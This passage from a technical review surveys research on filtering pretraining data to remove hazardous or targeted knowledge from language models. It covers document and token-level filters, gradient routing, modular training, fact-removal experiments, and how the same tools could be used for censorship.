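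O'Brien's main evidence is his own filtered models, which he describes in a series of short posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, as close to chance on dangerous biology, with no notable loss of general knowledge. In his reply to Wei, he added that their scores on the biology questions in MMLU hadn't fallen notably either. He concluded that a model could keep a college-level understanding of biology without the dangerous part. Chen and colleagues also found no significant loss in ordinary science, though their filter removed less of the target knowledge.

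O'Brien said that replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. This suggests that the filter does cause such a loss, and that the replacement text accounts for part of the filter's apparent precision. Another laboratory might get worse results with a similar filter if it didn't add such text.

He also argues that perhaps only a few scientists benefit from the removed knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. If so, a developer could give over 99% of users a filtered model and offer registered biologists a separate one.

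This argument is reasonable, but it is based on how many users are affected rather than how much benefit is lost. A few hundred vaccine researchers could account for much of the good a model does in biology. The number of people affected also depends on how precise the filter is. If it removes a lot of ordinary text about COVID, nurses and journalists will notice too.

Wei and O'Brien could both be right. O'Brien showed that a small model can lose the knowledge that WMDP tests and keep textbook biology. Wei was concerned with much stronger models, which have to be useful to working scientists without helping anyone make a weapon. To find out whether both are right, someone would have to run the same filter on models of several sizes and report how much harmful and how much useful knowledge each one loses. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to do this but lacked the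 compute.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had raised a different doubt in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had filtered the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters from the earlier GPT-4o. Greenblatt saw no substantial drop on any biology task. He had hoped a good filter would greatly lower the model's score on a test of practical virology, but this one didn't seem to have. He guessed that the filter did very little, but gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect.

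Greenblatt's doubt about effectiveness also bears on precision. A filter that removes almost nothing will leave a model's scientific knowledge intact, so an unchanged science score is evidence of precision only if the score on the target knowledge has fallen. Outsiders couldn't check this for gpt-oss because OpenAI didn't release an unfiltered version. Greenblatt compared gpt-oss with o3 and o4-mini, other OpenAI models of similar ability. If OpenAI had used the same filters on those models, the comparison would be weak evidence of what the filters do.

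The answer may also vary by field. O'Brien wants to know whether a filter can remove offensive hacking knowledge without also removing ordinary software engineering. He expects this to be difficult, but says he once thought the same about biology.

### When harmful text helps

Filtering out harmful text can also remove something the developer needs later. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and the researchers ran the training twice for each mixture.

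Then they tried to make the models less toxic by steering. This method finds directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity away from them while the model writes. The table compares the models trained on clean data with those trained on 10% toxic data. The first two scores measure the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last measures how badly the models predict ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

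| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the toxic data made the output worse. With steering, the models that had seen toxic data became less toxic than the others.

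Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by what they call entanglement. Suppose a model represents each concept *i* as a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1. The entanglement of a concept is its greatest overlap with any other:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*

A developer can suppress a concept with an entanglement of 0 without disturbing any other, but suppressing one with an entanglement near 1 also suppresses something else. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added more examples of it. They didn't measure entanglement directly in the larger models, but they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity from those models' internal activity more accurately after the models had trained on toxic text.

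The benefit of training on toxic data peaked at a share of about 10% and then shrank, and the researchers expect the best share to differ for other models. The benefit also depended on the later treatment. When they fine-tuned models on examples of good answers, 10% toxic data lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6. Without later treatment, a model trained on toxic data is more toxic, which matters for open-weight models because users can switch off the steering.

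The more basic limit is that the result concerns toxicity, which is a behaviour. A model has to know what an insult is to avoid one, so examples are useful. A developer who wants a model not to know the distance from Warsaw to Kraków gains nothing by teaching it the distance and then suppressing it, since suppressed knowledge tends to come back. The result therefore better supports keeping text that describes a danger without the details than text that includes them. A page that explains why people shouldn't cheat in a quiz, but leaves out the answer, could help a model recognise cheating.

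### Filtering as censorship

Filtering can remove useful text by accident, but someone could also use the same methods to remove it on purpose. Ball and Hackemann argue that the techniques for making models safe are also tools for political censorship. Whoever chooses what a technique suppresses decides whether it protects people or keeps them ignorant.

They consider filtering the hardest of these techniques to misuse, because it requires control of the whole training process. But its effects are also the most thorough. A user may be able to trick a model into answering a question it would otherwise refuse, whereas a model trained without any text about an event can't provide information about it unless someone supplies that information later.

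Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes mostly from China. They cite 2024 *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Ball and Hackemann also cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship had already shaped the text available in that language. The developers of those models hadn't chosen the censored topics and may not have known about them.

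This evidence shows that censors filter training data, but not that safety research has helped them. Keyword lists are much older than that research, and a government can also simply ban a model. The worry is stronger for future methods. A topic filter that leaves a model knowing nothing about a region will raise suspicion, but a relationship filter could remove a single fact, such as which country a disputed town belongs to, and leave everything around it, so few users would notice.

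A censor would face many of the same difficulties as a safety team. Politically sensitive facts are often widely known, so they appear in many forms and can be inferred from many other facts. But a government that cares little about over-blocking can delete much more training data, and one that also controls newspapers and search engines can make the missing facts hard to find elsewhere.

The moral part of the argument mostly depends on who chooses the targets, but the technical part doesn't, because a classifier will learn whatever distinction its labelled examples contain. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. Keeping weapons instructions out of a model needn't do either, and the two researchers say explicitly that they don't want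 safety research to stop.

A filter can silence people even when its developers mean well. C4's developers had no apparent wish to do this, but their word list still removed 42% of the documents in African American English. Secrecy about filtering makes it harder to tell a careless filter from a political one, and a censor could disclose as little about its methods as the companies that O'Brien and colleagues describe.

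A safety team can't publish its list of dangerous relationships, but it could show the list and a sample of the deleted documents to independent auditors. Ball and Hackemann recommend giving auditors this kind of access, but acknowledge that it fails where the state is the censor. So they also call for tests that detect missing information without the developer's cooperation, and for enough competing models that users can compare answers.

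## Filtering passages and coping with wrong labels

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is harmful. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this. One is to judge every token separately, so that the rest of the page stays in the corpus. The other is to train on the harmful text too, but confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, and then delete those weights.

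### Hiding single tokens

When a model predicts a token in pretraining, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a low probability means a high loss. Training lowers the total loss. A token filter multiplies each term by a switch *m*:

*L* = Σ *m*ᵢ · (−log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Each token's loss is multiplied by 0 if the token is flagged and by 1 otherwise, so the model isn't trained to predict flagged tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford call this loss masking. They compare it with removal, which also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder so that the model can't use it as context either.

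A filter might flag "capital of Poland" in the sentence "The capital of Poland is getting a tram line, and Warsaw's cyclists are unhappy". With loss masking, the flagged words stay in the model's input while it learns to predict "Warsaw", which helps it learn the fact. Removal replaces those words with placeholders, but the model then has to learn from text with gaps.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. The researchers based their definition of medicine mostly on the exams they later gave the models. It includes virology and medical genetics but leaves out cosmetic surgery.

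They had no corpus with a label on every token, so they made one with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Other language models described the features and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these very strongly. A token next to a medical token also counts if it activates at least one of them, even weakly, and this rule repeats until no more tokens qualify. The label can spread this way from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

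Running this tool on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens of it. The classifier needs context, since "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term, and the word that shows which meaning is intended may come later in the sentence. An ordinary language model processes text only from left to right, so they trained two small models, one for each direction, and fed the internal activity of both into the classifier. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built the same way on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their document filter.

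### Results for medicine

To measure what a filter has removed, researchers often ask how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on the target subject:

*r* = (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss) / (compute spent on the filtered model)

An *r* of 1 means the filter had no effect, and an *r* close to 0 means the filtered model predicts the target text no better than a model that had hardly any training.

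For Rathi and Radford's largest models, *r* on medical text was about 1/7,000 with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of token filtering. Measuring by loss favours a method that directly stops the model from being trained to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford also set each filter at the threshold with the best F1, so the two filters may have removed different amounts of useful text. In a fairer comparison, using models with 521 million parameters, they varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology.

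Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on exam questions. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical questions, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and no worse on other subjects. On free-form health questions, another language model judged about a tenth as many of their answers correct, though Rathi and Radford also report the drop as up to twentyfold. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

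Removal withstood fine-tuning much better than loss masking. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Compared with a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens, the loss-masked model 3 times and the removal model 13 times. The gap between masking and removal fits the worry that a model still learns from flagged words when it can read them. Removal is therefore probably the better choice for a developer who wants to block a relationship.

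### How much wrong labels matter

The token classifier disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels, which were themselves imperfect. To see what a worse classifier would do, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share *q* of its decisions. The error rate is then:

*e* = 0.11(1 − *q*) + 0.89*q*

Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Most of the loss in the filter's effectiveness came from the first small increases in the error rate, and further increases had less and less effect.

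A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold until it catches nearly all the target text, and rely on a large model to learn most of its general abilities from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, although the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. This approach therefore mainly suits developers with compute and text to spare.

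Token classifiers can also be trained without labels for single tokens. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained new token classifiers on those labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those based on token-level labels. In another test, a large token classifier trained on labels from a much smaller one outperformed it, while a document classifier trained in the same way did worse than the classifier that supplied its labels.

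Random flips do less harm than a real classifier's errors, though. When errors are random, a filter that misses one medical sentence can still catch the next one like it, but a real classifier may miss the same odd phrasing every time. If 200 passages call Warsaw "the city where the Sejm sits", a classifier that hasn't learned that the Sejm is Poland's parliament will probably miss all 200.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

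When a filter misses harmful text, the model trains on it like any other text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that can cope with some missed text. For each piece of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change to lower the loss. Gradient routing blocks or rescales parts of the gradient, depending on the text. A developer can therefore let text about a dangerous subject change only certain weights, and delete those weights later.

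An early experiment shows that a label's effect can spread to related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and, whenever the next word was "California", let that prediction train only one of the many numbers that carry information through the model's middle layers. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", which the researchers had not labelled.

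They call this effect absorption and propose that it happens in three steps. First, the labelled text builds up features in the designated part of the model. Those features then also help predict related text that nobody labelled. Because the model now predicts that text well, little loss remains to make the rest of the model learn the same thing.

The designated part therefore has to be active while the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own module and sends unlabelled text only to the ordinary one. DEMix showed no absorption.

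They also tested removal on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove stories that mention forests or trees. Gradient routing removed more than filtering did when some of those stories had no label, but filtering was the most robust method when every story was labeled correctly. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories.

In a cruder test on a model of 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 common words, such as "virus" and "DNA", to a designated part of the model, then deleted that part. The deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of the biomedical papers in WMDP's forget set. The intended difference appeared only after a little repair training. Even after retraining on two of the papers, the model's loss on such papers was 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary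 text.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering*, by Igor Shilov and colleagues, describes a refined version called selective gradient masking. In each layer, the designated weights are those of one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 units that process each token separately. How the model trains on a passage then depends on that passage's label.

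| Training text | Designated weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target text | Active and learning | Active but frozen |
| Unlabelled | Active and learning | Active and learning |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Switched off | Active and learning |

The last row prepares the model to work without the designated weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

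The earlier method, by Cloud and colleagues, used a mask to block the gradient as it passed back through the network, which also altered the updates to weights that should have learned normally. The main change Shilov and colleagues made is to compute the whole gradient first, then discard the part that belongs to the protected weights.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without a label. After removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The share of the unlabelled text that "leaked" into the rest of the model was therefore:

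965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

This share is 1 by definition for a filter, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The share for the method stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, which suggests the method may improve with scale, although the largest of these models was tiny.

Spanish is easy to distinguish from English by vocabulary alone, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with biology in the English Wikipedia, using a model of 254 million parameters. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier and contained real errors, and many articles on other topics also contain some biology. The table gives *r*, converted from the researchers' estimates of lost compute.

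| Test text | Filter: biology | Filter: biology and neighbouring subjects | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| General knowledge | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

Selective masking removed the most biology. It kept far more of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter did, but much less than the narrow filter, which removed nearly as much biology. The models trained with either filter score above 1 on general knowledge because the freed compute was used to train them on more general articles.

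The 0.95 means that masking wastes about 5% of the training compute, measured on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also give a figure of 6%. For a large developer, even 5% of a training run is a lot of money.

The masked model's lead on biology is also weaker than it looks. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology, the masked model and the broad filter's model each needed 350 steps to catch up with the unfiltered one, the narrow filter's model needed 325, and a model treated with RMU needed 50. In a comparison that started from equal general knowledge, the masked model at first recovered faster than the narrow filter's model. Shilov and colleagues think masking may have erased some of the biology only superficially.

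Masking also needs some text that is certainly harmless, which in the Wikipedia experiment was a tenth of the articles on other subjects. It adds little over filtering when the labels are good enough. The researchers simulated classifiers of every quality on the Spanish task, and filtering removed as much as masking when the classifier caught every Spanish story. Masking had its clearest advantage when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them.

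### Newer results and the evidence for absorption

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every layer, and switched off the modules for subjects a given user shouldn't have access to. Their main models had 800 million parameters and were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text. Another 160 million tokens covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

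In one test, half of the training data had no label. On the removed subjects, *r* was 0.60 for the modular method and 0.85 for filtering. The modular method did clearly better, but 0.60 is still far from 0, partly because much of a small model's skill at predicting a technical paper is general skill with language, which neither method removes. Roland and colleagues calculate *r* from the learning curve of a single unfiltered model, while the other two teams compare models of different sizes, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the ones above.

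With complete labels, the modular method gave results close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and one result at 5 billion didn't fit the pattern, which they attribute to their settings. They haven't tested whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

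It is less certain that absorption explains these results. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly different texts would change different weights with all the masks off. Spanish text would change the designated weights much more than English text would, as expected if absorption occurs. But both languages would change the other weights by similar amounts, and the researchers acknowledge that the size of a change alone may not show what a model learns. Roland and colleagues still list the explanation as unconfirmed. Alex Cloud co-wrote all three papers, so a replication by a separate group would be valuable.

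### Two models from one training run

O'Brien proposed a filtered model for most users and an unfiltered one for registered biologists. Doing this with filtering alone requires a separate training run for each version.

Selective masking gives a full model for experts and a restricted one for the public in a single training run, since the developer can save the model before and after deleting the designated weights. But the developer has to trade the quality of the full model against the safety of the restricted one. The settings that worked best for removal left the full model with an *r* of only 0.15 on biology, because most of its weights were never trained on biology articles. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the designated part and let biology text change some of the shared weights, *r* rose to 0.70 in the full model, but also to 0.12 in the restricted one, more than twice the 0.05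 of the narrow filter.

Roland and colleagues make a similar compromise by letting half of the labelled batches also change the shared weights. Their full models performed better. In a test on children's stories, *r* on the subjects a model was meant to keep averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. With four modules, a developer can in principle switch on any of 16 combinations. Virology scores stayed the same when all four were on. Training five versions took about as much compute as training one ordinary model, whereas filtering took five runs. A developer that publishes the weights has to delete the modules first, because anyone who downloads the weights could switch the modules back on.

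Rathi and Radford suggest the simpler approach of training the filtered model first and then teaching a copy of it the missing subject. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training and is much less effective if it starts late. They infer that a developer could add the subject back fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still need substantial resources to do so.

### What happens to relationships

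For a relationship filter, the most useful part of this work is that it filters individual tokens. In the dumpling recipe, a token filter could hide "Polish capital" and keep everything else, including "Warsaw". But Rathi and Radford's classifier still filters by topic. The words "Polish capital" reveal the blocked fact only because "Warsaw" is in the same sentence, and a classifier would need examples of that particular relationship to learn this. The gap may also reveal something, because a model that often reads "Warsaw, the [gap] of Poland" could learn that the city has some special status in the country, even if it can't name that status.

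Neither method catches a premise that looks harmless. A token filter would flag nothing on the two pages that give the distances from the old inn to Warsaw and to Kraków, unless someone had listed the inn. Gradient routing could remove these pages only if they were absorbed, and the experiments show absorption only for text closely related to the labelled examples. A page about an inn looks like any other travel page, so the model would most likely store it in its ordinary weights. If absorption did extend to these pages, it would probably extend to other travel facts too, much as the number for California also came to represent Texas.

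Cloud and colleagues are more hopeful. They think routing could isolate a narrower ability than any filter can, but they don't claim it avoids the trade-off between removing harmful knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues warn that heavily overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate by any method.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) come closest to a test on individual facts in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article used its own random set of 100. The pool units learn what is specific to an article, while the shared units learn what many articles have in common. The developer removes an article by switching off its pool units.

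Ghosal and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained without the article. Facts that only the removed article could supply disappeared in both cases. Facts remained if other articles state them or if the retrained model could still infer them. The method therefore imitates a model that never saw the source, as its designers intended. But it would not let a developer remove a fact such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland), which is stored in the shared units because so many articles state it.

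The method is better suited to a rare fact whose danger is discovered late. Suppose the eighteenth-century diary that gives the distance to Kraków in "old miles" was a separate source in training. If a historian later works out the length of an old mile, a developer who still controls the model could switch off the diary without retraining. This would work only if no other source gave the distance. The developer would also need to have treated the diary as a separate source from the start, because Ghosal and colleagues don't yet have a way to remove material that wasn't.

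## What a model still knows after the stated fact is removed

Researchers can test a relationship filter directly by deleting a known fact from the training text, training a model on what remains, and asking the model for the fact. Several teams have done this with harmless facts such as capitals, birthplaces and product makers. Most filtered by co-occurrence, deleting any passage that named both the subject and the object of a triple.

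A stricter rule deletes any passage that names either Poland or Warsaw. It would delete a dumpling recipe that mentions Warsaw but not Poland, along with every page about Warsaw's trams.

### Removing both names or either name

Nadkarni and colleagues compared the two rules on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data and many snapshots from the training run. The researchers loaded a snapshot and repeated the next stretch of training with some documents changed. They targeted facts that the original model first got right at the end of that stretch and still got right at every later snapshot tested. They replaced each matching document with an unrelated one, nearly always of exactly the same length. They ran each experiment five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

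| Model size (parameters) | Training steps repeated | Facts targeted | Documents with both names | Documents with either name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1 billion | 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7 billion | 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

(With the stricter rule, both experiments on the smaller model had five fewer targets.)

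Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy on the target facts in all four cases, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for the relation. If the model had learned these facts only from co-occurrences of the two names in that stretch of training, its accuracy should have fallen to the baseline. Replacing the documents that contained either name completely stopped the model from learning the facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

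The stricter rule removes far too much data for most purposes. Many of the objects are countries or large companies, so the rule removes any document that mentions Canada or Google. The milder rule can also remove a lot of data when the list is long. Nadkarni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues removed 30% of a pretraining corpus to eliminate the co-occurrences behind one set of questions.

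The researchers also tried replacement documents that stated the same kind of relation about other entities. These had about the same effect as random replacements, so general text about capitals didn't make up for the missing text about a particular country and its capital. In the reverse experiment, they moved documents containing both names to an earlier part of training. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner.

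The main limit of this work is that the model had already trained on unedited documents. Some of the surviving knowledge may have come from those, so the experiment can't show how much would survive if a developer filtered the whole corpus.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, filtered a whole corpus, though only in one language. They further trained a 572-million-parameter model that had learned English on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, with some English mixed in to keep it from forgetting. They prepared several versions of the Persian text, each with the evidence for 500 triples removed in a different way. They tested each model in Persian, with one correct object and four wrong ones (distractors) for every triple. The distractors were either "hard" (close to the correct object) or random.

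| Persian training text | Tokens removed | Accuracy, hard distractors | Accuracy, random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Everything | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

The control in the last row removes about as much text as deleting every mention of the subjects, but keeps every sentence that names a subject or an object. Accuracy didn't fall, so the drop in the row above comes from the missing evidence, not the smaller corpus.

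With hard distractors, the model trained on all the Persian text scored 20.6 points above the English-only model, which serves as a rough baseline. Removing co-occurrences eliminated 6.6 of those points (about a third), and removing every mention of the subject eliminated 14.2 (just over two thirds). With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so these shares are approximate.

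Oji and colleagues suspect that co-occurrence removal failed because a model can learn a fact across sentences. In the text "Anna Nowak is a chemist. She was born in Gdańsk," neither sentence names both the person and the city, so the rule keeps both sentences and the model can learn where she was born. If the filter deletes every sentence that names Anna Nowak, the second sentence stays, but the text no longer shows who "she" is. Deleting whole documents, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, also solves this problem but removes more text.

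In another version, Oji and colleagues replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that named it but revealed nothing about it. Accuracy with hard distractors fell to 28.0%, which is 4.4 points lower than after deletion. They suggest that the neutral sentences gave the model a shallow idea of the subject that weakened what it had learned in English, or that so much repeated text simply harmed the model. The difference is small, so part of it may be noise.

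### Losses behind a small average

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models from scratch, so no earlier training could supply the facts. They trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the corpus, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

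To pass the test, the model has to rank the correct answer above an average of about 30 other candidates in each of three differently worded sentences, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". A model that guessed would almost never pass.

For each fact a model had learned, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities in the fact, whether by name, by a known alias or by a related word such as "Polish" for Poland. If either entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus, they also deleted every sentence that mentioned that entity without the other. They kept the other mentions of very common entities such as France, because removing those would have changed the whole corpus. Then they trained new models on the remaining text.

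Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points from 18.8% for Common Corpus, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% for Wikipedia. These averages understate the filter's effect because they combine losses with gains. The filtered models failed on facts that the full models had learned, 52 for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. The other figures in this table are calculated from the published percentages, with some rounding.

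| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Known by the full model | 113 | 660 |
| Lost after filtering | 52 (46%) | 261 (40%) |
| Survived filtering | 61 (54%) | 399 (60%) |
| Known only by the filtered model | 30 | 158 |
| Known by the filtered model | 91 | 557 |

The filter therefore removed a little under half of the facts it targeted. The gains come from facts that the full model got wrong, which the filter therefore never targeted. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to interference between answers. A model trained on a lot of text about Warsaw might rank it first as the capital of the Czech Republic. Once the filter has removed Warsaw from the training data, Prague can rank first. Developers should report accuracy on the targeted facts separately, because average accuracy obscures both the real losses and this side effect.

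The survival rates of 54% and 60% could be off in either direction. Even two models trained on the same text in a different order would get some different facts right. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so some of the 261 losses may have nothing to do with the filter. A fact also counts as lost if the model fails on just one of the three wordings. A user who tries several wordings could still get it, so the strict test probably understates leakage.

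### Guesses from names and common answers

Some of the surviving facts may be good guesses. A model trained on no text about Anna Nowak could still guess from her surname that she was born in Poland, and such guesses would often be right. If most of the products in a list come from one company, a model that has learned only that pattern can answer many questions about who made them. Researchers call these tendencies answer priors. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled facts even though a search found no passage that mentioned the entities together. Christoph and colleagues attributed this partly to priors and partly to related facts.

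The Persian experiment shows how much the choice of distractors can affect a model's success at guessing. Random distractors come from any fact with the same relation, so a question about an Iranian poet's birthplace may include three foreign cities, which the poet's name can help rule out. Hard distractors are other Iranian cities, and the name doesn't help to choose between them. After every mention of the subjects was removed, accuracy was 42.4% with random distractors and 32.4% with hard ones, compared with 20% for picking at random.

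A developer who uses easy distractors might conclude that the filter failed when the model is only guessing. Hard distractors are better for measuring what the filter removed, but they don't show whether the model is safe, because a good guess can help someone as much as real knowledge.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, accuracy stayed at least 30 points above a baseline that already allows for guessing the most common answers, so guessing can't easily explain all of the remaining accuracy. A model could still use clues from individual names, which the baseline ignores.

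### Knowledge learned in another language

Oji and colleagues left the English training data untouched, so their models could have learned a fact in English and used it in Persian. To measure this, they split the triples by whether the model answered correctly in English. After they removed every Persian mention of the subjects, the model got 39.9% of the Persian questions right if it knew the answer in English, and 24.4% if it didn't. Training on Persian had made some of the model's English knowledge available in Persian. Facts that are easier in any language can't account for most of the gap, because the English-only model scored 27.5% and 24.1% on the same comparison.

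This transfer was limited. Even for subjects mentioned 1 million to 10 million times in the English corpus, the model answered only 51% of the Persian questions about facts it knew in English, compared with 82% for the model trained on all the Persian text. Accuracy on subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions stayed close to the floor.

The team also compared globally known subjects with Iranian ones, which were far rarer in the English text. With hard distractors, 41.5% of the facts about globally known subjects transferred, compared with 25.0% of the facts about Iranian subjects. But the model knew only about 24 of the Iranian facts in English, so 25% is about six facts. The trend across all subjects is stronger evidence than this comparison.

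Co-occurrence removal must also have left evidence for many facts in the Persian text. On facts that the model got wrong in English, it still scored 30.1% in Persian after this filtering, only slightly below the 32.1% it reached with all the Persian text. The model is unlikely to have transferred those facts from English.

A filter that works only in English could therefore leave target knowledge in the Persian part of the corpus, and the model may be able to use some of it in English. Nobody has tested transfer from Persian to English with the same controls. The two languages also use different scripts and share almost no vocabulary, which may have hindered transfer, so a fact may pass more easily between similar languages such as Spanish and Italian.

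### Mentions that a name search misses

Every co-occurrence filter depends on finding the entities, and writers often don't use their full names. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that an article may also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". A search for the full name misses these mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" finds some of them but also returns pages about the city.

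Nadkarni and colleagues searched for exact names, so they probably missed many indirect mentions. Sindlinger and colleagues added aliases. Oji and colleagues listed several Persian spellings of each name, so two spellings of "Einstein" and five of "physics" gave ten pairs to search for. None of these lists includes "she" or "the team".

Gottesman and colleagues built a search for English Wikipedia that combines links added by editors, a program that matches names to entries in a database, and a program that works out which entity a pronoun or description refers to. It found more of the relevant passages than name searches did for 66% to 80% of entities. Its precision stayed above 97%, while the precision of name searches fell to as low as 27% as they returned more passages.

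This would solve much of the missed-mention problem, but it takes a lot of compute. Labelling Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens took eight H100 chips five days, or 960 chip-hours. At the same rate, the 500 billion tokens in the main corpus of *Deep Ignorance* would take about 133,000 chip-hours, more than eight times as much as O'Brien and colleagues needed to train a model. Checking only passages already flagged by a less compute-intensive filter would take less compute, but it would miss any mentions that filter failed to flag.

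Missed mentions may also matter less than one would expect from their number. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn facts better from passages that name the entities. A hundred passages that refer to Anna Nowak only as "she" probably teach the model less about her than a hundred that use her name.

### Influence functions and related text

Deleting passages and retraining shows whether a set of passages matters, but it requires a new training run for each set. An influence function estimates the effect of a single training example without retraining. Let *z* be a sentence in the training data and *q* the sentence that states the fact being tested. The score is:

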